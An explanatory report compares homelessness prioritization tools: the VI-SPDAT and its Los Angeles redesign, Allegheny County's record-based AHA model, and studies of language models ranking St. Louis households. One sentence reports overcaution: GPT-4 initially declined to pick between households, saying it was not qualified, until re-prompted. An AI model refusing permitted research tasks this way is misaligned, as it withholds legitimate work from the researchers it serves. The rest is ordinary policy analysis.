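The team then fitted a simple model that gave each VI-SPDAT answer points according to how well it predicted harm. The first version kept only nine of the 35 questions. Community members thought nine were too few, so the team refitted the model on 1,000 random resamples of the data and kept every question that received any weight at least once. That produced 19 questions, each worth at least one point. The ten extra questions barely changed the accuracy, but they make the form look more complete and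 the interview longer.

People now answer yes or no to questions that used to require a number. The change barely reduced accuracy, with the AUC falling from 0.636 to 0.635. Walter, who was one contact with emergency services short of a point on the old form, gets the point on the new one for a single ambulance ride.

The next table compares the old score with two versions of the new one. The "miss rate" is the generalised false negative rate, which is higher when people who came to harm had low predicted risks.

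| Version | AUC | Miss rate, white | Miss rate, Latino | Miss rate, Black | Black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.54 | 54% | 57% | 60% | 5.9 points |
| New weights, accuracy only | 0.64 | 55% | 55% | 58% | 2.2 points |
| Final 19-question form | 0.60 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 0.7 points |

An AUC of 0.60 is better than 0.54 but still poor. Of the 10% of people with the highest scores, 57% came to harm, compared with 49% under the VI-SPDAT.

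The team also built a model from about 100 facts, including people's past use of county health, benefits and justice services, and it reached an AUC of 0.83. The questionnaire answers therefore seem to limit accuracy more than the way the form adds them up. The comparison somewhat favors the records, because the harm being predicted is measured with data from the same agencies. Someone who already uses county hospitals is more likely to appear in county hospital data again.

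### How the racial gap closed

Better weights alone cut the Black–white gap from 5.9 to 2.2 percentage points. To close most of the rest, the team changed some of the outcomes from which the model learned:

1. It fitted a model and used it to estimate each person's risk.
2. Among people in the favoured group, such as white people, it took those with the lowest estimated risk who had nevertheless come to harm, and relabelled them as unharmed.
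3. In the other group, it took the same number of people with the highest estimated risk who had *not* come to harm, and relabelled them as harmed.
4. It fitted the model again to the altered data, then tested it on other people's real outcomes.

The team repeated this with different numbers of relabelled people until the AUC was above 0.60 and the gaps were below one percentage point. The altered labels push the model towards answers that are more common in the disadvantaged group. They also make it less accurate, so the AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.60.

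The gap closed mainly because the miss rate for white people rose from 54% to 61%. The rate for Black people also rose slightly, from 60% to 61%, so by this measure the new form is no better than the VI-SPDAT at identifying Black people at risk.

That can still help Black applicants, because a place in a queue depends on everyone else's score. But a small gap does not by itself show that a form is good, since a form that gave everybody the same score would have no gap and could not rank applicants.

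### Five points for jail

Most of the 19 questions are worth one point. The exceptions are:

- five points for more than 24 hours in custody in the past six months;
- three for more than three months without a stable home;
- two for wanting housing meant for people with HIV or AIDS;
- two for expecting drink or drugs to make housing hard to keep.

The model originally gave 14 points for custody, which the team thought looked absurd. They tried every value from 0 to 14 and chose 5. The custody question may also have helped to close the racial gap. If police detain Black homeless people more often, weighting that question heavily raises their scores, whether or not they are more ill.

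CESTTRR recommended that people with 17 points or more get a priority flag for PSH and that people below 17 remain eligible. The printed points add up to a maximum of 26, although the technical appendix gives 24. A 50-year-old who has not been in custody, isn't pregnant and doesn't want HIV housing can get at most 18, so they can miss only one point and still get the flag.

Angela, the invented 50-year-old with heart failure, depression and a recent hospital stay, would score 9 if her heart condition makes it hard for her to live alone. Denise, who is just as ill but has had no treatment, would score 6. The new form keeps the three-point gap that the VI-SPDAT produced between them, and both women score well below 17. One reason is that the team dropped the direct questions about mental illness. Depression now counts only indirectly, through events such as a call to a crisis line, a hospital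 stay or self-harm.

In the historical data, a threshold of 17 would have flagged about 5% of people, whereas more than 60% had reached the old threshold of 8. The team chose 17 partly because racial differences in who is missed grew at lower thresholds. But if 40% of people come to harm, flagging 5% can catch at most one in eight of them. With so many missed in every racial group, the miss rates can't differ much.

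### New wording, untested weights

While the data team set the points, the advisory board rewrote the questions. Members proposed new wordings, voted on them in an online survey and tried them out in role-plays. The VI-SPDAT asks whether drinking or drug use has led to someone being "kicked out" of a home. The new form asks whether drinking or drug use may have "created barriers" to housing, and adds that answering yes will not lead to punishment.

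Interviewers no longer give the form at the first meeting. They should find a private place, offer breaks after painful questions, and ask whether the client would prefer an interviewer who shares their race, gender or sexual orientation. These changes address many of the reasons applicants give for hiding problems and don't depend on the scoring.

But some of the rewording changed what a question measures. The points are based on old answers about being *homeless* two or more times in three years, but the new form asks about being *unsheltered* that often, so a person who moves between shelters no longer qualifies. The five-point question used to count any night in a cell but now requires more than 24 hours in custody. A man whom the police hold overnight and release in the morning would have counted in the data used to set the weight, but he now gets no points for it.

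The AUC of 0.60 and the small racial gaps therefore come from applying new weights to answers to the old questions. Nobody knows yet how accurate the reworded form is.

A pilot could have provided some evidence of whether the new form's wording led clients to disclose more, but the team did not keep any of their answers. In 2022, 18 case managers from nine agencies gave the form to 36 clients who had taken the VI-SPDAT within the past year. The community partners then asked for more Black, older and transgender participants, and 13 more clients took part in spring 2023. With the answers from all 49 clients, the team could have compared them with the same people's VI-SPDAT answers.

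The pilot does show that clients found the interview tolerable. Of those interviewed, 98% were comfortable with the process and 90% thought it gave a good picture of their homelessness, but only 55% of the 30 who remembered the VI-SPDAT thought the new form was better. Interviews averaged about 20 minutes. One case manager learned new things about two clients after working with them for more than a year. This is encouraging, but the case managers had been trained and had picked clients they already knew. Results may be worse when a busy outreach worker interviews a stranger.

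If the gentler wording gets people to say more, scores will rise without anyone's circumstances getting worse, as CESTTRR warns. More than 5% of people would then reach the threshold of 17, and the racial balance the team found there might not hold.

### Did Los Angeles adopt it?

Los Angeles took about three years to adopt the form, and in the meantime the city changed how it used the score. The Los Angeles CES's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) cites the project's findings on bias and states that the score will no longer be the main factor in deciding who gets PSH. To qualify, an adult still needed 8 points on the old survey or a recommendation from case conferencing. Among those who qualified, staff were to prioritise people who had been homeless, or enrolled in a programme, the longest.

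Under the same guidance, applicants needed identity documents to be matched, with few exceptions. For new buildings, staff were to invite about twice as many applicants as there are flats. The building then processes applications in the order they arrive. A person with 17 points who has lost their ID, or who fills in forms slowly, can therefore lose a flat to someone with 8.

In a July 2025 motion, members of the Los Angeles City Council (2025) still complained that flats stood empty while people with high scores waited for paperwork and people with lower scores, who were ready to move in, could not be matched. They asked for a report on "the new matching system CESTTRR" and how it differed from the current one, so the new form was probably not yet in general use. A committee backed the request that December (Los Angeles City Council, *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report*, 2025).

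By April 2026, Los Angeles County was training staff on the tool. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, a flyer from the county's homelessness department (HSH), describes it as a 19-item tool that "replaces the former VI-SPDAT/CES Survey for Adults". It is unclear whether Los Angeles also adopted the threshold of 17.

The flyer also says the tool can help connect a person to "the right type of housing". But CESTTRR had insisted that its score ranks people by vulnerability, and that staff cannot use it to determine whether someone needs PSH or RRH. The council motion makes a similar mistake when it calls the project a matching system. Communities also confused ranking people with matching them to housing when they used the VI-SPDAT, and a new questionnaire will not prevent them from doing it again.

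### A fair ranking can produce an unfair allocation

Even a perfect vulnerability score would not guarantee that racial groups do equally well, because it doesn't measure how much a home would help each person. The team also argues, on mathematical grounds, that a community generally can't give each group the same share of homes and also get equal outcomes.

Suppose a community has 40 homes to divide between two groups of 100 homeless people each. Without one of these homes, 50 people in group A and 42 in group B would get out of homelessness, and a home raises anyone's chance by 40 percentage points. If each group gets 20 homes, 58 people in group A and 50 in group B get out. To bring both groups to 54, the community has to give 10 homes to group A and 30 to group B. Choosing between equal shares and equal results is a political decision, which a more accurate questionnaire can't settle.

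The Los Angeles figures show how much allocation can differ from ranking. Black people made up 51% of those who got PSH between 2016 and 2018, even though the VI-SPDAT underrated them, and 45% of those who would have scored 17 or more on the new form. Giving PSH strictly to that group would have made Black people's share smaller than it was under the biased score, because other factors had evidently raised it.

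CESTTRR also simulated a system that assigns housing by estimated benefit instead of risk. In the simulation, the share of people who stayed out of shelters and street outreach for two years was at least 1.9 percentage points higher than in the historical record. Adding a rule to protect minority groups reduced that share by 0.01 points at most. These gains depend on estimates of how people would have fared with help they did not get, and the team presents them only as a proof of concept.

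## Did a prediction model built on county records do better?

On 28 August 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, replaced the VI-SPDAT with a statistical model called the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA). The model predicts harm better than the VI-SPDAT and gives Black and white applicants similar scores. But over the next 19 months, white applicants were still more likely than Black applicants to get into a housing programme, and the gap was about as large as before.

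The county wanted to stop asking people in a crisis about drugs, sex and self-harm because its own databases already held much of the information. It also doubted the answers, since many people with a jail record had told VI-SPDAT interviewers they had never been in jail, according to *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) by the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the New Zealand team that built the model.

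### From records to a score

A worker first checks that the applicant is homeless and which programmes they might qualify for, then runs the model. It draws on a county data warehouse that links records of shelter stays, street outreach, jail, court cases, child welfare, benefits and health care paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes the current version, in use since August 2025:

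1. The software turns the person's file into a list of facts, such as the number of days they have spent in jail. The county considered 796 of these and kept between 115 and 172 for each prediction.
2. Four separate models estimate the chance of four harms over the next 12 months if the person gets no housing: a mental health hospital stay, four or more emergency-room visits, a jail booking, and more homelessness, meaning a shelter stay or contact with street outreach. The last of these is new.
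3. Each estimate becomes a risk score from 1 to 20, and each risk score becomes points. A 20 earns 5 points, 18–19 earns 4, 15–17 earns 3, 10–14 earns 2 and 5–9 earns 1. Points for homelessness count triple, so they make up half of the maximum of 30.
4. The software sorts the totals into ten groups of roughly equal size, and people in the top group get a final score of 10.

Among people who scored 10, 58% were homeless again within a year, compared with 32% of all applicants. Single adults usually need a 10 to get permanent supportive housing or rapid rehousing, while families need at least a 7. Some beds are only for veterans, young people or people fleeing domestic violence, and chronically homeless people still get priority.

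The first version of AHA used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts much as the VI-SPDAT adds up points. The current version uses random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Walter could recompute his VI-SPDAT score by hand, but he could not recompute his AHA score by hand even if he had his whole county file.

### The fallback and the override

Some people have too few records for the model, so staff must give a questionnaire, the Alt-AHA, to anyone whose ID in the warehouse is less than 90 days old, who has recently moved to the county or has not lived there consistently, or who is fleeing domestic violence. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes these rules and reports that staff sometimes use the questionnaire in other cases. The model still produces a score, and the county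 uses the higher of the two scores.

Applicants cannot opt out of AHA. Staff who think a score does not fit what a person has told them can raise it in case conferencing, and a county coordinator makes the final decision on each referral, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). But Cheng and colleagues point out that strict eligibility rules limit how far staff can change someone's place on the waiting list.

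### How accurate is it?

The table gives the AUC for each harm, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Harm within 12 months | VI-SPDAT | AHA, 2020 launch test | AHA before the 2025 update | AHA after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health hospital stay | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency-room visits | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Homelessness | 0.52 | not reported | 0.54 | 0.68 |

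AHA predicts every harm better than the VI-SPDAT does. The developers found the same weak relationship between VI-SPDAT scores and harms among people who got no housing, so the VI-SPDAT's poor results were not just a side effect of high scorers getting homes. However, AHA's launch figures look too optimistic. They came from 1,726 assessments, while the later figures come from a much larger set covering 2016 to 2024. The county had also retrained the model in late 2020, so the columns are not exactly comparable.

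The last row is the most surprising, because the county used AHA for five years to decide who should get a home, although the tool predicted who would be homeless again barely better than guessing. In 2020, the developers had tried to predict long-term homelessness but gave up because those models were less accurate. The county records homelessness only when someone returns to its services.

Much of the improvement may have come from fitting the weights to outcomes rather than from using the county's records. The Alt-AHA uses VI-SPDAT questions with weights fitted to the same harms, and its AUCs are 0.78 for mental health stays, 0.74 for emergency-room visits and 0.70 for jail. Los Angeles gained less, however, when it fitted weights to outcomes. According to the county's FAQs, the Alt-AHA is slightly less accurate than the AHA, but that comparison uses AHA figures of 0.74 to 0.84, while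 the same document gives 0.66 to 0.72 for the current model.

### What changed in 2025

Recent data was hard to use for retraining because people with high scores had been getting homes, which may have prevented the harms the model was meant to predict. The county trained the new model only on people who had not received PSH or RRH, and gave extra weight to those who resembled the people who had. In the usual form of this weighting, a person who had an 80% chance of getting a home but didn't get one counts as 1/(1 − 0.8), or five people, representing themselves and four similar people who were housed. This works only if the county knows why staff chose one person over another. The county estimated each person's chance of getting a home from their score, chronic homelessness, membership of a priority group and caseworker, so anything else that affected the decision could still distort the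 results.

The update moves housing from women to men. Women's share of the single adults who score 10 falls from 30% to 23%, and their share of the families most likely to get housing falls from 83% to 71%. The county explains the change by noting that 38% of men were homeless again within a year, compared with 26% of women. It concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", which is true for race but hard to reconcile with these figures for gender. Women who stay with a violent partner to avoid a shelter would not appear in the shelter records, so the measured difference in risk may be too large.

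Before the launch, an outside audit, Eticas' *Algorithmic Audit of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (2020), found a low risk of unfairness by race but a medium risk by gender, with women "slightly under-protected". The model's page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), lists no outside audit of the 2025 version. Two academics reviewed the update, one of whom had led the development of the original.

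It is also unclear whether the model now uses race. The FAQs say it does not, but the methodology report from the same month lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic facts the county considered. The homelessness model kept 29 of them, so if that list is right, it almost certainly uses race or ethnicity. Given OrgCode's legal advice against using race, the county should clarify this.

County staff have since built a separate model that predicts, when someone enters a shelter, whether they will stay for a long time. In *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, Díaz, Martínez and colleagues (2026) report that 31% of people in the top tenth of predicted risk had a long stay, compared with 12.5% of everyone. They estimate that housing the people at highest risk would prevent 2.4 times as many long stays per home as the current approach. Most people leave the shelter within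 weeks, so a home given to someone at random often goes to a person who would have left anyway. But people who leave a shelter may still have no home, and the estimate depends on how well housing works for the people at highest risk. Some of them may be like Ruth, who needs more care than a flat provides.

### Did Black applicants get more housing?

Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the switch. They also ran AHA on the older cases to compare both tools on the same people. They counted applicants as served if a PSH, RRH or transitional housing provider enrolled them, even if they had not yet moved in.

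| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average AHA score for the same period | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Average AHA score, after | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Served, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |

The two tools ranked people very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.22, and staff followed the new one. Before the switch, an applicant's AHA score had no clear relationship with being served, after adjustment for eligibility. Afterwards, each extra point was associated with about 35% higher odds of being served. Yet the racial gap in service did not shrink, at 3.1 percentage points before the switch and 3.8 after. In both periods, Black applicants were served at a little over four-fifths of the white rate.

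The researchers attribute this partly to the Alt-AHA. Staff gave it to 24.5% of white applicants and 11.8% of Black applicants, mainly because white applicants had less data in their records. Among people who took it, 30.0% of white applicants and 15.4% of Black applicants were served. Calculated from the published figures, the gap among applicants who didn't take it was only one or two percentage points.

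Taking the higher of two scores also gives people who answer the questionnaire a second chance at a high score. If both scores were random, 20% of people would get a 9 or 10 from AHA alone, but 36% would get one from at least one of the two. The real scores of people who had both were unrelated (rank correlation −0.02). The rule may still be fair, since a low AHA score may only mean that the person has few records, but white applicants benefited from it more often.

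The researchers' other explanation is eligibility. White applicants were more often chronically homeless or disabled, and both can qualify someone for PSH. The researchers also mention veteran status, but Black applicants were more likely to be veterans, so it is unclear how this would have helped white applicants. The Alt-AHA evidence is also weak, because only 399 people took the assessment and the racial difference among them was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for eligibility.

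The developers had expected a large change. In a simulation before the launch, they allocated 415 beds for single adults, first by VI-SPDAT and then by AHA, under the same rules. Black people got 127 beds (31%) under VI-SPDAT and 203 (49%) under AHA. In Cheng and colleagues' data, about 46% of the people served were Black before the switch and 47% after. These figures are not fully comparable with the simulation's, because the study left out people of other races. The county also probably never followed the VI-SPDAT as strictly as the simulation assumed, so there was less bias to remove.

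A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of the new tool from everything else that changed at the time. Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order took effect in March 2020, AHA launched in August, and the order ended in the county in September. The county also hurried to house people during the pandemic, which may be why it served more people of both races. The study did not compare the county with a similar one that kept the VI-SPDAT. The researchers also had ties to the tool or the county. One led the tool's development, another advised on its methods, and a third had worked part-time for the county. The county could comment on the paper but not block it.

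### What a record measures

Hospital visits depend on whether people can get to a hospital as well as on how ill they are. The Centre for Social Data Analytics acknowledged in 2020 that a sick person without transport may visit the emergency room less often than a healthier person who can get there. For a similar reason, it dropped substance use treatment from the predicted harms. People in treatment have a problem, but they are also getting help with it.

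Angela and Denise, the invented women who are equally ill, show how this affects a score. Angela has had hospital care. Denise has had none, but she has a record in the data warehouse because she claimed benefits ten years ago. An outreach worker has recorded seeing Angela in the park but has never met Denise. The risk scores below are invented, but the points follow the county's rules.

| Predicted harm | Angela: risk score | Points | Denise: risk score | Points |
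|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health hospital stay | 18 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Four or more emergency-room visits | 16 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Jail booking | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Homelessness (triple points) | 16 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| **Total out of 30** | | **17** | | **5** |

On the VI-SPDAT, Angela had 8 points. Denise had 5, partly because she could tell the interviewer about her heart and her nights outdoors. Under AHA, nobody asks her about these. If the outreach worker had recorded both women, Denise would have 11 points, so her place in the queue depends a good deal on whether an outreach worker meets her in the park and records it.

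The fallback may not help Denise, because the 90-day rule depends on the age of a person's ID, and an old ID can belong to a nearly empty file. Her ID is old enough, so nobody has to give her the questionnaire unless a worker notices the problem. Someone who arrived from Ohio last week has no file and would get the questionnaire automatically. The county estimates that about 5% of cases lack enough data, but in Cheng and colleagues' study, staff used the Alt-AHA for 18% of single adults after the launch.

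Jail records raise the same doubt as in Los Angeles, since unequal policing would give Black applicants more points even if they were no worse off. Similar average scores for the two groups therefore do not prove that AHA measures need equally well in both. Points added by heavier policing may be offsetting points lost to unrecorded illness, and the people who gain points are not necessarily the ones who lose them.

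The developers did not train the model to predict death, but applicants in the top tenth by predicted risk were about twice as likely as the rest to die within a year. This is the best evidence that the records still reflect real danger, though it cannot show how many people like Denise the model misses.

Few researchers test for such problems. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) reviewed 57 papers and found that only nine examined fairness or bias. The models that predicted risk mostly relied on a narrow set of easily counted administrative data.

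### What workers and homeless people objected to

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people about a housing algorithm in an unnamed US county that also scores people from government records. Twelve participants were or had been homeless, four were county outreach workers and five worked for non-profit services. The researchers showed each person eight short comic strips about how the system was designed, with a blank panel where they could say what they would do. The researchers then revealed what the county had done.

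Some participants rejected ranking people for a basic need. Others accepted it but thought the algorithm measured the wrong things. Hospital and jail stays cost public agencies money, and one service provider suspected the county was measuring those costs more than harm to homeless people. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. The person's record looks better even though their health has probably got worse. "The lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need," the worker said. One formerly homeless man had left a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times.

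Participants disagreed about whether the system should consider race. One provider asked how a system could be fair if it ignored the discrimination Black people face, while several homeless participants, including a Black person quoted in the paper, wanted everyone treated alike.

They wanted the county to consider people's own accounts alongside the numbers, to train workers to judge when a score is wrong, and to check whether people kept their homes afterwards. Several also thought the data could do more good if the county used it to offer people other services or to spare them from telling the same story to every agency.

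Contesting a score was difficult. Workers could give a backup questionnaire or ask for an exception, but their managers discouraged both. One worker asked for an exception for a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored only 3. Workers did not know how the algorithm weighed the facts, and one said the developers had told their supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". The paper describes no way for applicants to appeal on their own. One woman tried to phone the county to update her information but could not reach anyone.

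These are the views of 21 people, whom the researchers recruited largely through county staff and service providers, so they cannot show how often the algorithm gets someone wrong. But participants did identify specific faults once someone explained the design to them. Some in the county had doubted that people without technical training could do this. The county held sessions about the algorithm before the launch, but workers and providers said there had been no follow-up since, whereas providers used to discuss changes to the old questionnaire at least once a year.

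## Do language models rank homeless households consistently?

Researchers have used language models to read the answers from real VI-SPDAT interviews in St. Louis, Missouri, and judge which of two people should be housed first. In 2025, two small models gave such different rankings from one run to the next that a person's place on the list depended largely on chance. In 2026, with a new prompt, small models were much more consistent, but no published study has checked whether those rankings put the right people first.

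### Ten pairs of households

The first part of the 2025 study repeated an experiment originally done with people. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) recruited 458 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them which of two homeless households should get a place in transitional housing. Participants knew that the other household would go to an emergency shelter. The households came from St. Louis records, and a statistical model had estimated each one's risk of needing homeless services again within two years, both with transitional housing and with shelter only.

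The researchers distinguished two principles. A *vulnerability-oriented* choice gives the place to the household whose risk would be greatest if it got only shelter. An *outcome-oriented* choice gives it to the household whose risk would be lowest with the place. In the invented example of two applicants for a flat, the first principle favours Ruth (90% risk without the flat, 70% with it) and the second favours Carl (60% and 10%). The second principle does not always pick the person who would benefit most. Someone whose risk would fall from 10% to 5% would come ahead of Carl, although Carl's risk would fall by ten times as many percentage points.

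Of 179 people who saw only the risk predictions and got no instructions on whom to favour, 94 were consistently outcome-oriented and 67 consistently vulnerability-oriented. When people saw only facts such as income and disability, both groups picked the outcome-oriented household about 40% of the time. When they saw the predictions as well as those facts, the outcome-oriented people picked that household 68% of the time and the vulnerability-oriented people 27%. People apparently had a principle but could not apply it reliably from a description alone, because they could not tell who was at risk.

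Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, gave the same ten pairs of households to eight language models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model judged each pair ten times. GPT-4 at first declined to choose on the grounds that it was not qualified, so the researchers repeated the prompt until it chose.

The models behaved much like the public. When shown only household data, a model usually gave the same answer each time it was given a pair, but it followed one principle for some pairs and the other for the rest. When shown only risk predictions, each model stuck closely to one principle. Seven of the eight were outcome-oriented, but GPT-3.5 made the outcome-oriented choice only 6% of the time.

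The lean towards outcomes matters because coordinated entry generally puts the most vulnerable households first. The ten pairs were chosen so that the principles would conflict, but conflicts are also common in practice. When Kube and colleagues drew random pairs of St. Louis households and used exact probabilities, the principles conflicted about a third of the time. This rose to 63% when they drew five households for one place.

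About a third of people seemed to switch from prioritizing vulnerability to prioritizing outcomes if they had seen the algorithm's predictions in an earlier task. Everyone in that experiment had first made their own predictions, and those who never saw the algorithm's mostly stayed vulnerability-oriented, by 23 to 12. It therefore seems to have been the algorithm's predictions that changed people's minds. Pokharel and colleagues saw no such switch in models, but the models had only made their own predictions and never saw an algorithm's, so it is unclear whether models and people differ in this respect.

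### From pairs to a ranking

A waiting list can have hundreds of people on it, and language models order long lists unreliably. *Pairwise ranking* instead has the model compare two households at a time and pick one. A separate calculation, called *rank aggregation*, then combines these choices into a single list.

The simplest way to combine the comparisons is to count how often each household wins. But if the model compares only some of the pairs, a household can collect wins just by facing weak opponents. The St. Louis researchers used a method called Rank Centrality, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. It works like a marker that keeps moving from one household to another that the model preferred to it. Over many moves, the marker spends the most time on households that beat strong opponents, and the method ranks households by the share of time it spends on each.

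The records came from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people assessed between 2021 and 2024. The researchers gave the models each household's answers to the VI-SPDAT, which has 35 to 54 questions depending on the version used for each group. Comparing every pair of single adults would take 52,650 judgements, so the researchers drew about 40% of the pairs at random. Across the three groups, one run of one model still takes about 180,000 judgements.

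The researchers kept these confidential records on their own computers, so they could not use models such as GPT-4 that run on a company's servers. They used Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model instead. Each model ranked each group twice.

### Two runs of the same model

The table shows how well the two runs agreed, measured by Spearman's rank correlation. This statistic compares people's positions on two lists and usually gives a somewhat higher figure than Kendall's tau.

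| Group | Llama, run 1 against run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 against run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

If the usual relationship between the two measures holds, the two runs put about two-thirds of pairs of households in the same order in the best result (0.48) and about half in the worst (0.03). Two random lists would also agree on about half.

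Suppose St. Louis had 68 homes for these single adults, the number who got intensive help in the records. If the city had housed the first 68 people on Llama's list, a second run using the same information about each person would have replaced about 46 of them, assuming the positions follow bell curves.

The VI-SPDAT is also unreliable, but its errors come from the interview, not from adding up the points. A model that reads the interview answers inherits those errors and adds new ones.

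### Comparison with scores and placements

The rankings also correlated only weakly with the city's own scores. The correlation between Llama's rankings and the VI-SPDAT was between −0.07 and −0.20, so Llama tended slightly to put low scorers first. For DeepSeek, it was between 0.04 and 0.22. Correlations with the Risk/Medical Frailty Score, another St. Louis tool, were also weak, ranging from −0.03 to 0.16 across the two models.

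A model that disagrees with the VI-SPDAT is not necessarily wrong, given what researchers have found about the tool. The prompt may also explain part of the disagreement, because it asked which household to "prioritize for transitional housing" without saying whether to favour the neediest or those who would do best there. Pokharel and colleagues read each answer as a judgement of who was more vulnerable. But an outcome-oriented model would often pick the less vulnerable household, and most models in the first experiment were outcome-oriented.

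The researchers also checked how well each score or ranking predicted who got rapid re-housing, transitional housing or permanent supportive housing. Among single adults, the AUC was 0.69 for the VI-SPDAT, 0.62 for both Llama rankings and at most 0.52 for DeepSeek. For families and young people, no score or ranking had an AUC above 0.57.

The VI-SPDAT had an advantage here, since caseworkers were supposed to use it when making these decisions. The margins of error for the VI-SPDAT (0.62 to 0.76) and Llama (0.54 to 0.70) also overlap. A ranking that predicted caseworkers' decisions perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

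Llama's AUC of 0.62 is odd for a ranking that ran slightly against the VI-SPDAT. Some of the rankings were close to random, so a few AUCs should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, but all eighteen in the main results are above it. This could be because the calculation counted each ranking in whichever direction fitted the placements better. If so, Llama's 0.62 could mean that the people it ranked *lowest* were more likely to get help.

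### Which answers drove the rankings?

To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers turned every possible answer into a yes-or-no fact, such as "sleeps in a car". They fitted a regression that predicted each household's place on the list from these facts. The size of each coefficient shows how large a change in position goes with that fact, and the coefficient's sign shows the direction.

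The five most influential facts changed from run to run. For single adults, living in a car had a small positive coefficient in Llama's first ranking and a small negative one in its second. For families, living in a car went from having almost no effect to having the strongest effect on the list. In one of each model's rankings of young people, the top five facts were all missing answers, such as a missing answer to a question about head injuries. On the VI-SPDAT, a missing answer generally adds no points.

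DeepSeek was more consistent with single adults, and its two runs also agreed most closely for that group. Moving between friends' sofas and shelters had the strongest influence in both runs, and in the same direction.

This analysis adds little to the correlations, because two unrelated rankings will be influenced by different answers. Some answers also came from very few people, so their coefficients would be unstable even if the rankings were stable. In one DeepSeek ranking of families, four of the top five coefficients were 0.0003 or smaller, so the answers explained almost none of the order.

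### Counting contradictions

Two runs can disagree because the model's judgements contradict one another or because it made too few comparisons. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) separates these problems by measuring agreement between two runs with Kendall's tau and counting contradictions within a single run.

The simplest contradiction is a *circular triad*: the model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A. No list can satisfy all three judgements. If a model has compared every pair among n households, the number of circular triads is

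T = C(n,3) − Σ C(s,2)

where s is the number of comparisons a household won, and the sum runs over all households. C(n,3) is the number of ways to choose three households from n, and C(s,2) is the number of ways to choose two from s. The formula works because every consistent group of three has exactly one household that beats the other two. Adding up C(s,2) counts those groups, and whatever remains must be circular.

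The *coefficient of consistency*, written ζ (zeta), compares T with the largest number of circular triads possible:

ζ = 1 − T/Tmax

Tmax is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A ζ of 1 means no contradictions, and a ζ of 0 means as many as possible.

As an example, suppose a model compares the five invented applicants from earlier sections.

| Applicant | Put ahead of | Wins (s) | C(s,2) |
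|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Angela, Denise, Walter | 3 | 3 |
| Angela | Denise, Walter, Carl | 3 | 3 |
| Denise | Walter, Carl | 2 | 1 |
| Walter | Carl | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | Ruth | 1 | 0 |

There are C(5,3) = 10 groups of three, and the last column adds up to 7, so T = 10 − 7 = 3. Tmax is 5 × 24/24 = 5, which gives ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

All three contradictions come from the model putting Carl before Ruth. For example, it also puts Ruth before Angela and Angela before Carl, which implies that Ruth should come before Carl. It may have compared most pairs by risk and this one by benefit. If it had put Ruth before Carl, ζ would be 1.

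With only five people, a single answer can change ζ a lot. Coin flips would give an average ζ of 0.5, higher than this model's 0.4. For 30 people the average would be about 0.09, and for several hundred almost 0, so ζ is much more informative for larger groups.

Pokharel and colleagues also report an inconsistency rate, the share of all groups of three that are circular. Their printed formula divides T by C(n,2), the number of pairs, but to match their description it should divide by C(n,3), the number of groups of three. With five people both numbers are 10, so the rate in the example is 0.3 either way. With 325 people, the printed formula would make the rate more than 100 times too large.

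A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a program shuffled the list before each run and answered every question from the shuffled list, its answers would be consistent within a run but differ between runs. If a program gave the same contradictory answers in every run, it would produce the same list each time. A program that ranked people alphabetically would score perfectly on both measures.

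### The 2026 results

The follow-up used the same St. Louis records and again compared 40% of the pairs. It retested Llama-3-8B and also tested a newer 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Group | Llama: ζ | Llama: tau | DeepSeek: ζ | DeepSeek: tau | Qwen: ζ | Qwen: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 | between 0.84 and 0.93 | 0.90 or more |
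| Families | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Young people | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

These taus mean that two runs put 93% to 97% of pairs in the same order. The ζ values mean that 2% to 5% of groups of three were circular, compared with 25% for coin flips. In the example of the 68 homes, a second run of Llama would now replace about 6 people instead of 46.

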